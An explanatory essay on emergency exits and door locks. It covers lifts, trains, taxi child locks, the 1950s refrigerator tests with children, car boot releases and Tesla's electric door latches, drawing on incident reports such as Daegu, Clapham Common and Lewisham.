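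The standard also doesn't give passengers a way to overrule the camera. A different system, on a Shanghai estate that made its lifts depend on face recognition in February 2023, shows what this can mean in practice. Residents who hadn't registered couldn't get the lifts to move, and their access cards no longer worked. Several called the police, who fetched a guard to unlock the lift with his own face, the Xinmin Evening News (2023) reported. The guard could override the system but these residents couldn't, and an elderly woman living alone on a high floor had to find a neighbour and wait for the police before she could go home.

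Some Chinese districts now send a person instead of stopping the lift, as others do. Zhang Jingshu (2026) reports in *电动自行车电池入楼AI告警* that residents of Beijing's Xicheng district had begun hiding batteries in shopping trolleys and opaque bags. Cameras at the entrances therefore also flag people carrying suspiciously heavy loads, and staff check the pictures. Someone then visits, usually within three minutes, and asks the resident to take the battery outside. This is more intrusive than a camera that looks only for bicycles, and it needs staff on call, but a wrongly flagged resident can explain the mistake and still use the lift.

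## Train doors and passenger emergency releases

A train door may open onto a platform and, a few seconds later, onto a dark tunnel with a live rail. Lift designers could adopt door restrictors because the shaft is nearly always more dangerous than the car, but the danger outside a train changes as it moves. Some train designers give passengers an emergency release, usually mechanical, and accept that people may climb down onto the track. Others leave emergency door opening to staff, who should know where the train has stopped and whether the current is off.

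Passengers' survival in a train emergency depends on more than whether they have an emergency door release. In the 2003 subway fire in Daegu, South Korea, 192 people died even though passengers had a release, while everybody survived the 2023 incident at Clapham Common in London, where passengers had none.

### Daegu, 2003

On the morning of 18 February 2003, a man set fire to an underground train as it pulled into Jungangno station in Daegu. About four minutes later a second train arrived on the opposite track, and the fire spread to it. Most of the dead were on that second train, according to AP's *S. Korean Fire Probe Focuses on Errors* (2003).

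The second train's driver opened the doors, saw smoke pouring in and shut them again. *This Month in Korean History* (2026) recounts that an automatic fire detection system then cut the power to both trains, so the second one could not leave. While trying to get instructions from the control centre, the driver told passengers three times to stay seated. They sat in the smoke for about six minutes before the control centre told the driver to get out.

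The driver left and took the master key. Removing it shut down nearly everything on the train, including the normal opening and closing of the doors, according to *In 2003's Daegu, disaster plays out underground*. The driver told police he had thought the doors were open and the passengers gone. Police said the doors were open on only two of the six cars, AP reported.

Accounts differ on how many people died aboard this train, which was standing at a station. *In 2003's Daegu, disaster plays out underground* puts the number at over 100, while other histories of the fire give 79.

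The train had levers for opening the doors by hand, which should have let passengers out even without the key. Park (2025) reports in *'Near repeat' of Daegu disaster averted in Seoul subway fire* that few passengers knew how to use the levers or had time to, and that most of the victims lay near unopened doors. The levers were also of little help because passengers had been told three times to stay in their seats.

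Opening the doors might not have saved everyone. In *Early Response System And Improvement Of Fire Safety Performance*, Roh, Hur and colleagues (2004) also blamed the trains' flammable and toxic interiors, poor communication between the drivers and the controller, and smoke control equipment that could not cope with a large fire. People who got off still had to find their way out of the station through the smoke.

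Jeon and Hong (2009), in *Characteristic features of the behavior and perception of evacuees*, surveyed survivors. Poor visibility was the greatest obstacle for 68.7%, and 93.3% got no significant help from the exit lights. Only 12% left by the proper routes. About a quarter at first reacted passively instead of trying to escape. Passivity was probably more common than that, because the survey could not include people who died after waiting too long.

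### Clapham Common, 2023

On 5 May 2023, smoke and a burning smell entered a Northern line train as it was leaving Clapham Common station. There was no fire. The likely source was debris heating up on part of the train's electric braking system, according to *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). A passenger pulled the emergency alarm, and the train, which was carrying about 500 people, stopped with two cars in the tunnel and the other four beside the platform.

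Passengers could pull the doors apart by 115 mm, enough to free a trapped bag, but could not open them fully. The driver could not open the doors at the platform without also opening those in the tunnel. The only remaining option was a valve on the outside of the train, which station staff can use to open individual sets of doors once the train is stationary.

| Time after the train stopped | What happened |
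|---|---|
| 54 seconds | A station assistant on the way to the platform reports heavy smoke by radio. |
| About 1 minute | People on the platform start trying to force the doors. |
| 2 min 17 s | The assistant, now on the platform, asks the station manager for permission to open the doors. |
| 2 min 23 s | The station's evacuation alarm sounds. |
| 2 min 26 s | Passengers start to leave through the doors between the cars. |
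| About 2 min 45 s | Somebody on the platform breaks a window with a tool, and passengers climb out. |
| 3 min 6 s | The assistant asks again and says that passengers are panicking. |
| 4 min 38 s | Control room staff tell the assistant to open the doors. |

By then about 100 people had got out on their own. A few reported minor injuries. The platform is only 3.7 metres wide and has a track on each side, so people could have fallen onto the far track if another train had not happened to pull in there.

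The assistant spent 2 minutes 21 seconds seeking permission that the rules did not require. London Underground's rule book allowed staff to use the valve in an emergency, but it didn't define "emergency", and the assistant had learned always to ask first. The manager was busy shutting the station gates beside a noisy road and caught only part of one radio call. The driver was trying to reach the control room and made no announcement to the whole train until the assistant was opening the doors.

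A similar incident happened at Holland Park station in 2013, when about 13 passengers climbed out between the cars of a smoky train during a four-minute wait. London Underground added the case to its drivers' annual training. It dropped the case in 2016, when it cut that training from four days to one, and the driver at Clapham Common had never heard of it.

Since then, London Underground has changed its procedures for drivers more than its rules on who may open the doors. *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2025), a letter from the British rail regulator, describes the company's response. Drivers must now speak to the whole train first, and use the radio's mayday button whenever an alarm stops a train partly outside a platform. Company and outside experts at a workshop watched the camera footage again and judged the passengers' actions "logical, measured and mutually agreed".

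The same workshop discussed why the assistant had not felt able to act alone. But London Underground kept its existing rules on the valve while consultants studied the risk, because drivers had recently moved two trains with their doors open after staff used the valve incorrectly. Those incidents are a fair reason for care, but they are a better reason to install an interlock that stops the train from moving than to make an assistant wait for a radio call.

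### Seoul, 2025

On 31 May 2025, a man poured petrol on the floor of a Line 5 train in Seoul and lit it. Passengers pulled red levers under the seats, opened at least 39 of the train's 64 doors, and walked through the tunnel to a nearby station. Nobody died, and 23 people needed treatment for smoke inhalation, according to Park.

It is tempting to credit the levers, since the trains in Daegu had them too and hardly anyone there used them. But a lot more had changed in 22 years:

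| | Daegu, 2003 | Seoul, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interior | Polyurethane foam and vinyl-coated floors, which burned fast and gave off toxic smoke | Polycarbonate seats and synthetic rubber floors, and the fire did not spread |
| Driver | Had no detailed manual to follow | Had practised a very similar fire a month earlier |
| Instruction to passengers | Stay seated | Move to a different car |
| Other trains | A second train entered the burning station | The control centre stopped incoming trains |

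Passengers in Seoul also reported the fire over an intercom that reaches the driver and the control centre at the same time, a system Seoul Metro installed after the Daegu fire. The driver and several passengers then put the fire out with extinguishers before the fire brigade arrived.

The interiors probably made the biggest difference in Seoul because they kept the fire in one place. Passengers could walk away from the flames inside the train, and they might well have survived even if the doors had stayed shut for several minutes. The door levers also mattered, since smoke quickly filled the burning car. Using them was reasonably safe because the control centre stopped the other trains, but safety experts still warned afterwards that opening doors and entering tunnels without instructions can be dangerous.

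### Lewisham, 2018: onto a live rail

British main-line trains have a release at each set of powered doors that lets passengers open them even if the train has lost power, provided it is travelling at less than 5 km/h. This override depends only on speed, so it works beside a live rail as well as at a platform.

On the evening of 2 March 2018, a train near Lewisham station in south-east London could not pull away because ice on the power rail kept it from drawing enough current. The train behind, which was crowded and had no toilets, stopped at a signal about 10 metres short of the platform. RAIB's *Self-detrainment of passengers onto lines that were still open to traffic* (2019) describes how, after 63 minutes, a passenger used the emergency release and climbed down. The power rail was live, and another train had passed that door two minutes earlier.

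The current beside the train was switched off about three minutes after the driver's emergency call. More than 30 people left the train and walked along the track. Three others got off the train behind and crossed lines that were probably still live. Luckily, nobody was seriously injured.

The people who stayed on board also suffered. Staff had planned to turn off the current for 20 minutes to clear the ice. Because passengers were on the track, they could not safely turn it back on, and it stayed off for nearly three hours. Lights and loudspeakers faded as batteries ran down. Ten trains were stuck, most for around four and a half hours.

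Yet the railway could have prevented most of it. An emergency rule allowed signalling staff to send the waiting train past the red signal and into the platform once the train ahead had moved far enough. They seldom used the rule, and they kept expecting the train ahead to get going. At 18:40 the shift manager rang the control centre to explain a plan to use the rule. A minute later the driver made an emergency call to report a passenger on the track, which interrupted the conversation.

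### SkyTrain, 2014: forcing the doors

SkyTrain, a driverless railway in Vancouver, Canada, broke down twice in five days in July 2014, for unrelated reasons. *SkyTrain Service Disruptions on July 17 and July 21, 2014* (McNeil Management Services, 2014), an independent review for the operator, TransLink, traces the causes of both failures.

On 17 July, a circuit board failed in a computer that controlled part of the network. The newer spares had different connectors, so staff took a board from a training simulator. The repair took three hours. Getting the trains running again took about three more, because staff had to drive each one to a set point and enter it into the system by hand.

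On 21 July, an electrician working alone short-circuited a power panel with a screwdriver that lacked proper insulation. The control room lost its lights, phones, radio and loudspeaker system, but the trains kept running. Staff assumed everything had stopped and reset the main power switch, which stopped every train. If they had known the trains were still running, they could have used a software procedure to bring them all into stations first. The shutdown lasted nearly five hours.

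On both days people began to leave the trains after about 30 minutes. It was over 20°C outside, and the older trains had no air conditioning. A walkway runs along the whole line, and nobody was hurt, but leaving made things worse for those who stayed. When a door opens, SkyTrain's controllers have to assume that somebody is on the track and cut the power to that section. This also stops the ventilation on every other train there, so more people want to get out. The review warned that a delay of five or ten minutes can grow to hours this way.

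Some of the forced doors would not close again, so attendants couldn't drive those trains to a station until someone repaired the doors. Officials estimated that service on 21 July would have resumed 90 minutes to two hours sooner if passengers had not forced the doors, according to the Surrey Now Leader's *Human error blamed for second SkyTrain shutdown*.

The estimate deserves a little caution because it shifts some of the blame to passengers at a time when TransLink was facing heavy criticism. Even if it is right, the shutdown would still have lasted at least three hours. The operator's own rules also added to the wait. Only one train at a time could move under manual control, so an attendant who reached a train might have to wait there with the passengers. Some people who stayed on board on 17 July waited nearly two hours.

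### Alarms that depend on where the train is

A passenger alarm lets people stop a train or call for help, but it does not let them leave. On the Northern line, pulling the alarm applies the emergency brake if any part of the train is beside a platform. Anywhere else, it alerts the driver, and the train continues to the next station, where staff can give more help.

There are sound reasons for a train to continue to the next station in an emergency. If it stops in a tunnel, everyone has a long walk past live rails, and a person who has collapsed needs a paramedic on a platform. But the design depends on the train still being able to move and the next station being safe, and the second train in Daegu met neither condition.

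Clapham Common exposed a different weakness, in how the alarm and the door controls treat a train that is only partly in the platform. The alarm stops the train as if it had arrived, but the door controls treat it as not having arrived because some of its doors face a tunnel wall. Anyone who pulls the alarm in the few seconds when the train is pulling out can therefore stop it where neither the passengers nor the driver can safely open the doors. Under the ISO standard for emergency stops, designers should rule out such dangers beforehand. Letting the driver open the doors car by car would remove much of the problem. The only doors these trains can keep shut while opening the rest are the first and last sets of double doors. That works at short platforms but didn't help at Clapham Common, where two whole cars were in the tunnel.

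### Trains with nobody in charge on board

Railways describe automation using grades from an international standard, IEC 62267. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail safety regulator, uses these grades in its *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024) to set out what an unattended passenger train should be able to do.

| Grade | Name | Who drives | Who handles an emergency on board |
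|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | On-sight | A driver, who also keeps a safe distance from other trains | Staff |
| 1 | Non-automated | A driver, while the system keeps trains apart | Staff |
| 2 | Semi-automated | The system keeps the speed safe and may drive between stations, while a driver watches the track | Staff |
| 3 | Driverless | The system, which also watches for obstacles. Staff may still work the doors | Staff |
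| 4 | Unattended | The system, which also works the doors | The system, staff in a control centre, or both |

The Northern line fits grade 2, since its trains run automatically between stations with a driver in the cab. London's Docklands Light Railway roughly matches grade 3. SkyTrain, which has roaming attendants but no one assigned to each train, is closest to grade 4. Putting a staff member on every train would have cost TransLink almost 20 million Canadian dollars a year, according to McNeil Management Services.

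ORR's general test for grade 4 is whether the whole system is at least as safe as one with human drivers and signallers. Its more specific principles deal with several of the failures described above.

Ordinary train doors should work only when the train is stationary, with its brakes on, and correctly lined up at a platform. In an emergency between stations, doors may be enabled only once the train has stopped and can no longer move by itself, and normally only on the less dangerous side. These principles don't require a handle that passengers can use without permission. A train could meet them with doors that open only after a controller enables them, so passengers would not have a guaranteed exit.

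**Self-evacuation.** ORR expects some passengers to get out anyway. If someone opens a door without authority, the train must make an emergency stop and alert the controllers, and the electricity supply must go off. Controllers or the system can then halt other trains nearby. At Lewisham, people were on the track for minutes before all this had happened. The train may not restart until an authorised person has recorded the cause, how it was resolved and that it is safe to continue.

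As on the Northern line, a passenger alarm outside a station doesn't stop the train at once. It alerts controllers, who direct the train to the next suitable stopping point. A passenger who has pulled the alarm and feels the train carry on can still stop it by forcing a door, which is much more dangerous.

**Communication.** Passengers must be able to talk to a controller from every carriage, including from wheelchair spaces, and the train must report a fault if the link fails in any carriage. When an alarm goes off, pictures from the nearest camera should appear on the controller's screen. The link must also keep working through a power loss or control system failure for as long as the operator's worst foreseeable incident would last. SkyTrain would have failed that requirement on 21 July 2014, when one tripped circuit left the control room unable to speak to passengers.

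An on-board fire alarm must alert the controllers and bring up the camera pictures. An unattended train may not enter a station or tunnel where there is a known fire unless a competent person has recorded the suspected cause and that the fire poses no risk to the train, and has then authorised entry. A rule like this, properly followed, would have kept the second train out of Jungangno station. The operator must also plan for prompt evacuation, but ORR does not prescribe a method.

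The operator needs an evacuation plan, with timings, for every part of the line. The plan should avoid leaving people on a stationary train "for extended periods of time", and it must work at least as well as having staff on board. ORR doesn't say how many minutes count as extended. This is perhaps the biggest gap, because whether passengers will tolerate locked doors depends largely on how long they have to wait.

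### How long passengers will wait

| Incident | When people began to leave | Conditions | What they had heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clapham Common | After about 2½ minutes | Smoke, with the platform just outside | Nothing useful from the driver |
| SkyTrain, both days | After about 30 minutes | Heat, with no staff on most trains | Very little, and on 21 July the loudspeakers had failed |
| Lewisham | After 63 minutes | Crowding and no toilets, with the station in sight | Regular announcements with little new in them |

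Three places are too few to separate the effects of information and smoke, and smoke probably explains most of the difference between Clapham Common and the rest. People who think they are about to burn will leave within minutes. RAIB, drawing on crowd research, adds that fear spreads from person to person in a packed space and may keep growing until someone with authority explains what is happening.

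The two SkyTrain failures make a slightly better comparison. The loudspeakers failed only on the second day, but the first people left after about half an hour both times. The lack of announcements doesn't seem to have made them leave sooner, though many more people left on the second day. A transit police spokesperson said it "frightened a lot of people", according to the Surrey Now Leader. But the second failure also stopped the whole network, and passengers had seen others walk away four days earlier, so the lack of announcements can't explain all of the increase.

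The driver at Lewisham spoke to passengers regularly, but for nearly half an hour the signallers gave the driver no specific new information, and the railway had made no backup plan that the driver could describe. McNeil Management Services similarly warned about repeating stock messages. It endorsed SkyTrain's new practice of making an announcement immediately and then every two or three minutes, as long as each contained new information.

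The review also proposed that staff should aim to reach a stopped train in about 20 minutes, before people start to leave. That target is sensible for a hot, stationary train with no sign of fire, but far too slow for a smoky one. No realistic number of roaming staff could reach a smoky train in time, so passengers would need a release they could work themselves. Even in a simple breakdown, an attendant has to be able to do something on arrival. On 17 July one reached the first train after 24 minutes, but clearing all the trains took two hours. RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, concluded from Lewisham that on busy lines "serious delays can themselves be a safety issue".

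Persuading passengers to wait helps them only if waiting is safe. At Clapham Common the driver guessed that the smell was a routine brake problem, which was close to the truth, and telling passengers so might have kept them in their seats. In Daegu the driver told passengers to stay seated without knowing how bad the fire was. Passengers in a smoky carriage cannot tell a well-informed announcement from a mistaken one, and a lever beside the door lets them act on their own judgement if the announcement is wrong.

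## Child locks in taxis and releases inside car boots

A rear child lock takes away the choice that a door lever gives train passengers. While the lock is on, the inside handle of the rear door does nothing and only somebody outside can open the door, according to MotorBeam, an Indian motoring site. On many cars the control is a small lever on the edge of the door, out of reach once the door is shut. On others the driver operates the lock electrically from the front, as with the Hyundai lock described earlier.

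The child lock is meant to stop a small child from falling out of a moving car or climbing out into traffic at a red light, but it also stops an adult from opening the door. A trapped passenger might lower the window and reach for the outside handle, but in most cars the driver can lock the rear windows too.

American law requires a rear side door to have a lock that stops the inside handle from working, and allows the control for it to be within reach of either the driver or the passenger beside the door. Similarly, when Volkswagen asked whether adding an inside release to a hatchback's rear door meant that it also had to fit a lock, the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), replied that it did.

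These rules work well when the driver is a parent. In a taxi, the driver is a stranger.

### India takes the locks out of taxis

CarBlogIndia reported cases in Bengaluru and other cities in which a cab driver had used the child lock to harass a woman. India's transport ministry changed its rules after these cases. It had asked manufacturers to look into the misuse nearly a year earlier, according to Autocar India's *Child locks to be disabled in all transport vehicles from July 2019* (2018). On 29 November 2018, the ministry wrote to the transport commissioners of every state and union territory.

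Autocar Pro's *MoRTH mandates deactivation of Child lock system in all transport vehicles* (2018) reports that the notification warned child locks "may be misused by criminals in case of taxis", especially against women. From 1 July 2019, child locks had to be disabled in every commercial passenger vehicle with up to eight seats besides the driver's, including traditional taxis and cabs booked through apps such as Ola and Uber. The requirement does not apply to private cars.

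The rule has a drawback for families, because a parent who takes a taxi with a toddler can no longer use the child lock. But the toddler has a parent in the next seat, while a woman travelling alone has nobody to open a locked door for her.

A bigger weakness is that "disabled" could mean only that the driver has flicked the lever to "off". The driver can flick it back in a second before the next passenger gets in, and she won't find out until she pulls the handle. State officials, including those of Karnataka, where Bengaluru is, are responsible for inspections and would have to check that the lever no longer works at all. It is hard to find good evidence on how many cabs comply or whether assaults have become rarer.

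### The killing of Samantha Josephson

On 29 March 2019 Samantha Josephson, a 21-year-old student at the University of South Carolina, got into a car she mistook for her Uber. The driver, Nathaniel Rowland, kidnapped and murdered her. Police said the child locks were on, according to *Morris Prosecutor*, a notice from Morris County in her home state of New Jersey. Prosecutors said Rowland had used them to trap her, according to Fox Business' *House passes Sami's Law to crack down on rideshare impersonation*. A jury convicted him in 2021 and he is serving a life sentence.

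The laws that followed are meant to help passengers recognise the right car. New Jersey passed one in 2019 that requires rideshare cars to have markers on their front and back windows. According to Good Morning America, companies must also issue placards with the driver's name, photo and number plate, and a code that passengers can scan to confirm the driver's identity.

President Biden signed a federal "Sami's Law" on 5 January 2023 (The Daily Gamecock, *Sami's Law leaves lasting legacy 4 years after tragedy*, 2023). The law mainly orders research and does not require any change to child locks. According to CDIA, a trade body for companies that supply consumer data, it required Congress's audit office to study topics including background checks on drivers. The office has since released a report on attacks in rideshare cars (WFTV, *New report released on rideshare attacks as part of ‘Sami’s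 Law’ requirement*).

India and the United States were responding to different crimes. Rowland was an impostor in a private car, so a ban on child locks in taxis would not have applied to him, but a scannable code might have kept Josephson out of his car. A code would not protect a passenger whose attacker is the driver she booked. Only a change that manufacturers make to the doors of every car would help in both situations.

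### Two hundred children in a playhouse

Child locks exist because small children can work a door handle when they shouldn't. In the 1950s American officials needed a handle that small children could work, because children were climbing into refrigerators and suffocating. Nobody knew what sort of handle a frightened two-year-old could use in the dark.

The National Bureau of Standards' *Preliminary Report on a Study of Child Behavior* describes tests of releases that its staff ran with children in the summer of 1956. The manufacturers' association paid most of the cost, and the refrigerator industry supplied three of the releases. The engineers built a plywood playhouse with an inner space about the size of a large refrigerator, 40 inches high, 25 wide and 18 deep (102 by 64 by 46 cm). They tested 201 children aged from 21 months to just under six years, most of them children or grandchildren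 of Bureau staff.

A researcher played ball with each child and led them towards the playhouse, where a Donald Duck cartoon was showing on a small screen. Once the child was absorbed in it, a hidden observer shut the door, the cartoon stopped and the playhouse went dark. The observer watched through an infrared viewer and let upset children out within three minutes, or sooner if they were very distressed.

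| Release | What opened the door | Children who got out |
|---|---|---|
| Stiff latch | An 18-pound (80-newton) push on the edge of the door | 9 of 31 (29%) |
| Magnet | A 12-pound (53-newton) push on the edge of the door | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| Glowing ring | Pressing the ring, usually with 5 to 6 pounds (about 25 newtons) | 7 of 41 (17%) |
| Glowing knob | Turning, pushing or pulling the knob | 34 of 50 (68%) |
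| Magnet with a moving floor | Pushing the door, or pushing sideways against the floor | 12 of 16 (75%) |

The other 31 children had a device that measured their strength but could not open the door. Of the 170 who had a chance to escape, 83 did, just under half.

The ring needed the least force of the three industry designs but did worst. It glowed, but the word "push" in the middle didn't, so nobody could read it in the dark, and few of these children could have read it anyway. Bain, Faegre and Wyly (1958), who published the full results, found that 40% of children given something to grasp tried to turn it like a doorknob, and only 9% pushed it. When the engineers put a knob on the same latch, the success rate rose from 17% to 68%.

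Age mattered at least as much as the device. Excluding the moving floor, only 2 of the 28 children aged up to two and a half escaped, compared with 35 of the 54 aged over four and a half. All 11 children aged around four who had the knob escaped.

The younger children's difficulty was only partly a lack of strength. They tended to bang and slap the door, and some of these blows were hard enough to work the stiff latch but too brief. A few children opened that door a fraction of an inch, but it snapped shut when they let go. Bain and colleagues classed 24% of children as making little or no effort to get out. Half of the five-year-olds did not cry out, so a parent in the next room might not have known anything was wrong.

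The experiment could not reproduce a real entrapment, and some of the quiet older children were apparently waiting for the cartoon to come back on, so the results probably make the releases look slightly less effective than they were. But unlike a real refrigerator, the playhouse had a fan to keep the air fresh.

The research staff had qualms about shutting toddlers in a dark box and consulted a child psychiatrist beforehand. Eight months after the tests, mothers of 96 of the children told interviewers that they had seen very little lasting effect. Some of the children still talked about the playhouse with pleasure, and a few with resentment.

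### What happened to refrigerators

Congress passed the Refrigerator Safety Act on 2 August 1956, while the tests were still running. It required refrigerators sold across state lines to open easily from inside, and officials used the test results to define "easily". The rules took effect on 30 October 1958, and manufacturers usually complied by fitting a magnetic latch, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC).

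The researchers had found that trapped children mostly push on the door they came in by. If the door is held shut by a magnet, pushing is enough to open it, so children don't have to find anything in the dark or understand how the magnet works.

As a compromise, the standard allowed doors that took up to 15 pounds (67 newtons) of force to open, the same force that starts the timer on a delayed-egress lock. The three-year-olds in the experiment exerted only about 10 pounds on average. The epidemiologist Kraus pointed out in *Effectiveness of Measures to Prevent Unintentional Deaths of Infants and Children* (1985) that a significant proportion of the children tested could not have opened such a door.

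Even so, the law seems to have worked. Kraus went through California's death certificates from 1960 to 1981 and found 84 children who had suffocated in refrigerators or freezers, often two or three together. From 1972 onwards, none of the incidents involved a refrigerator made after the law took effect. People were throwing such refrigerators away by then, since an informal survey of one Los Angeles dump in 1983 found several.

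Kraus was careful about the cause. California had also made it illegal to abandon a refrigerator without removing its door or latch, and parents may have become more watchful. But those changes would have made both old and new refrigerators safer, so they don't easily explain why all the deaths were in old ones.

The law's benefit was slow to arrive because a refrigerator from the 1950s lasted about 15 years. The California death rate peaked in 1966–68, long after the law took effect. Nationally, the CPSC recorded 96 children's deaths in refrigerators from 1973 into the 1980s, and was still telling owners of old models to take the doors off.

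### Releases inside car boots

Car regulators took longer to act. In 1984 William Proehl petitioned NHTSA to require a release lever inside every new car boot. The agency refused because it thought the chance of anyone using the lever was "remote". It reasoned that boot lids spring open, so whoever pushes one shut has to stand behind the car, where they can see anyone inside.

That reasoning did not account for children who climb in and pull the lid shut. In three weeks of July and August 1998, eleven children died in three such incidents. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Interior Trunk Releases* (1999) proposed the rule that the agency had rejected 15 years earlier. By then the agency knew of 19 children aged six or under who had died in boots between 1987 and 1998, all of heatstroke, in some cases combined with suffocation.

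Crime was the other reason. Janette Fennell, who began campaigning after her own kidnapping, had collected more than 900 reports of people trapped in boots. An FBI specialist told the agency's expert panel that kidnappers might forget about a release lever, or might tie up or hurt their victims because of it, but declined to guess which they would do.

Carmakers now had to design for much the same children as the refrigerator engineers had. Ford chose a T-shaped handle that opens the lid with a one-inch pull. Ten seconds of garage light makes the handle glow visibly in a closed boot, and a full charge lasts up to eight hours. Ford tested 27 children aged three to five, and 18 at least partly recognised what the handle and its symbol were for. General Motors (GM) sold owners of older cars a lit handle and a switch that someone had to move deliberately before the lid would latch. The switch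 suited toddlers better because it didn't depend on a trapped child doing anything.

The rule has applied to new cars since September 2001. A manual release must be easy to see in a closed boot. Manufacturers may instead fit an automatic release, which must detect a person and unlatch the lid within five minutes.

GM wanted to use an automatic release, and its dispute with the regulator, NHTSA, was an early argument about how far to trust a machine to recognise people. Its sensor detected movement and objects warmer or cooler than the boot. A basketball rolling on a bend could trigger it by mistake, and GM did not want boots opening on the road. It therefore asked NHTSA to let the system work only when the car was stationary with the ignition off, and only if the person inside kept reaching for the sides of the boot for three minutes. It also wanted drivers to be able to switch the system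 off temporarily.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2001) rejected all of these requests. In two of the 1998 incidents, relatives drove around looking for the missing children, in one case for nearly an hour, without knowing they were in the boot. It isn't clear whether any of the children were still alive by then, but a release that worked only in a parked car could not have helped them. If the release worked only with the ignition off, a kidnapper could disable it by leaving the key turned.

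The worst of GM's conditions was that a trapped child had to keep moving. A child psychologist had told the panel that small children in a boot tend to "shut down" and wait for rescue, much like the quarter of children in the playhouse who hardly tried to get out. GM's system would have required more effort from them than a lever did. The agency also refused to allow an off switch that would let drivers disable a safety device "simply for purposes of operational convenience".

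Each condition would have reduced false alarms but also left some trapped people inside. GM could have avoided the problem by fitting a release handle as well, since a basketball can't operate one.

The regulator made a concession to Porsche, whose cars have their boots at the front. A front lid that opens on the road blocks the driver's view, and hard braking could throw the trapped person out. While such a car is moving, the release is therefore allowed to free only the first of two catches, which lets in air and may attract attention. The speed threshold is now 5 km/h, according to FindLaw's *Standard No. 401; Interior trunk release*. This conditional override has a sound physical reason, but it means a kidnapped person has to wait for the driver to slow down.

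Release handles inside car boots don't work for everyone. *Effectiveness of Manual Trunk Release Handles* (Inman, VanderStoep and Lynam, 2003) tested three lit or glowing designs with three- and four-year-olds in a mock boot. The failure rate among the three-year-olds was "quite high", and no design led to faster escapes than the others.

Boot releases appear to work much better in real use than in the laboratory. *Emergency Trunk-Release Lever Saves Lives* (Geiger, 2012) reports that the campaign group Kids and Car Safety knew of no child who had died in a boot fitted with the release, compared with at least 22 in older cars since 2002. The group lobbies for such rules and may have missed some deaths, and most cars on the road for much of that decade were older ones, but the difference is still large. Children often get trapped together and only one of them has to work the handle, which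 may explain part of the gap between the laboratory results and real use.

### Could software set the lock?

Nobody has a good reason to shut a person in a boot or a refrigerator, so the release can always work. But a small child in a back seat may be safer behind a door that won't open. NHTSA left estate cars out of its boot-release rule partly because it was concerned that a child in the back might open the rear door while the car was moving.

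A car with a camera or seat sensor that could distinguish children from adults could switch the child lock on for a four-year-old and off for a grown woman. This would have let Josephson open her door, which neither India's rule nor New Jersey's could have done, but only if the system recognised her as an adult and the driver could not override it.

Both conditions are hard to meet. Some adults are smaller than some ten-year-olds, and the back of a car is often dark at night, when a lone passenger may most need the door to open. A driver who wanted to trap somebody could cover the camera. Parents would also demand a manual setting for when the software mistook their child for an adult, and an attacker could use it too.

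The two possible mistakes also do different amounts of harm. If the software mistakes a child for an adult, the child can open the door, but there is usually a parent in the car who can intervene. If it mistakes an adult for a child, the adult may be locked in alone with an attacker. Software could therefore reasonably be allowed to switch a child lock off when it detects an adult, but not to switch one on by itself. In a taxi, the lock should be off by default, as India requires. An electric latch would also need a mechanical release, because a flat battery could otherwise trap an adult even if the software had identified them correctly.

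Another approach is to fit a second release that works without software and that adults can operate but small children can't. Of the 31 children whose strength the playhouse researchers measured, the two strongest, both five-year-old girls, pushed with 29 pounds (129 newtons) of force. A lever that needed more force would have been too stiff for every child in the group, but it would also be too stiff for some frail or elderly passengers. A movement that is awkward for small hands, or a handle beyond a belted child's reach, would probably be better than a stiff spring.

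## Car doors that open by electric switch

In an ordinary car door, pulling the handle moves a cable or rod that lifts the latch. The doors of many newer cars, especially electric ones, normally open with a button or sensor that has no such link to the latch. It sends a signal to an actuator, a small motor that pops the door open, as Electrek explains.

The button sends a signal instead of moving the latch itself, so software can intervene. A Tesla, for example, can keep its door shut on the first press when a cyclist is approaching. But the actuator also needs electricity, and in the best-documented cases of people trapped in these cars, the power had failed and software had not blocked the door.

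### When the low-voltage supply fails

An electric car has a large battery that drives the wheels at several hundred volts and a much smaller one, usually of about 12 volts, that runs the lights, computers and door latches. The large battery keeps the small one charged. If the small battery dies, the doors can stop working even when the car has plenty of range left.

A crash can also cut power to the door latches. The car normally disconnects the large battery after a bad impact to prevent electric shocks. The latches then depend on the small battery and its wiring, which the impact may have damaged. The inside button and the outside handle share this supply, so one fault can disable both.

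Every Tesla model has a mechanical release in front that opens the door without power, although its design and position vary. In the 2022 Model 3, it is an unlabeled lever in front of the window switches that opens the door when pulled up, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a summary from the regulator's defects office.

When a Tesla loses power, it is harder to get out from the back seat than from the front. The 2022 Model 3 has no mechanical release in its rear doors, so rear passengers have no guaranteed exit. NPR's *China bans hidden car door handles, a design popularized by Tesla* (2026) reports that in some Teslas, rear passengers have to take off a speaker cover and pull a cable. The Model X is built this way. Many Model Ys have a cable under a mat at the bottom of the rear door pocket, but some have no mechanical rear release.

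Tesla's manual describes and illustrates the front lever, but says to use it only when the car has no power or when otherwise necessary. Most drivers will therefore press the button thousands of times and may never touch the lever before they need it. An occasional passenger probably hasn't read the manual.

### Getting out and getting in

Kevin Clouse, a Tesla owner in Georgia, was trapped in a Model 3 in 2023, according to Fortune (2025). The car had hit something head-on and caught fire, and the electric door controls had failed. Clouse couldn't find the manual lever in the front, so he climbed into the back and escaped through a rear passenger window, according to Scientific American's *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* (2026). The rear doors would not have helped him, because only the front doors in that car have a manual lever.

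Clouse could not get out, whereas some parents of small children have been unable to get into their 2021 Model Ys. Typically, a parent had just strapped a child into the back seat before a drive, or had got out afterwards to fetch the child, and found that none of the outside handles worked. NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 174,000 of these cars on 15 September 2025, after nine owners, four of whom had broken a window, reported being unable to open the doors (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

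The front levers were of little use in these cases because a toddler strapped into a child seat can't reach them, and the door couldn't be opened manually from outside. Tesla's manual describes how to restore power by connecting a separate 12-volt supply to two points on the outside of the car. Like the auxiliary release on a factory gate, this is poorly suited to emergencies, because a parent in a hot car park is unlikely to have the equipment or know the procedure.

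Nine complaints can't show how common the fault is, because NHTSA counted only owners who chose to fill in a questionnaire, and an owner who got the door open after five minutes probably didn't. They also don't prove the cause in each case. NHTSA inferred that the locks were getting too little voltage, partly from invoices showing that garages had replaced the small battery afterwards. None of the nine owners reported an injury. They didn't report seeing a low-battery warning either, so a careful parent would have had no reason to expect the door not to open.

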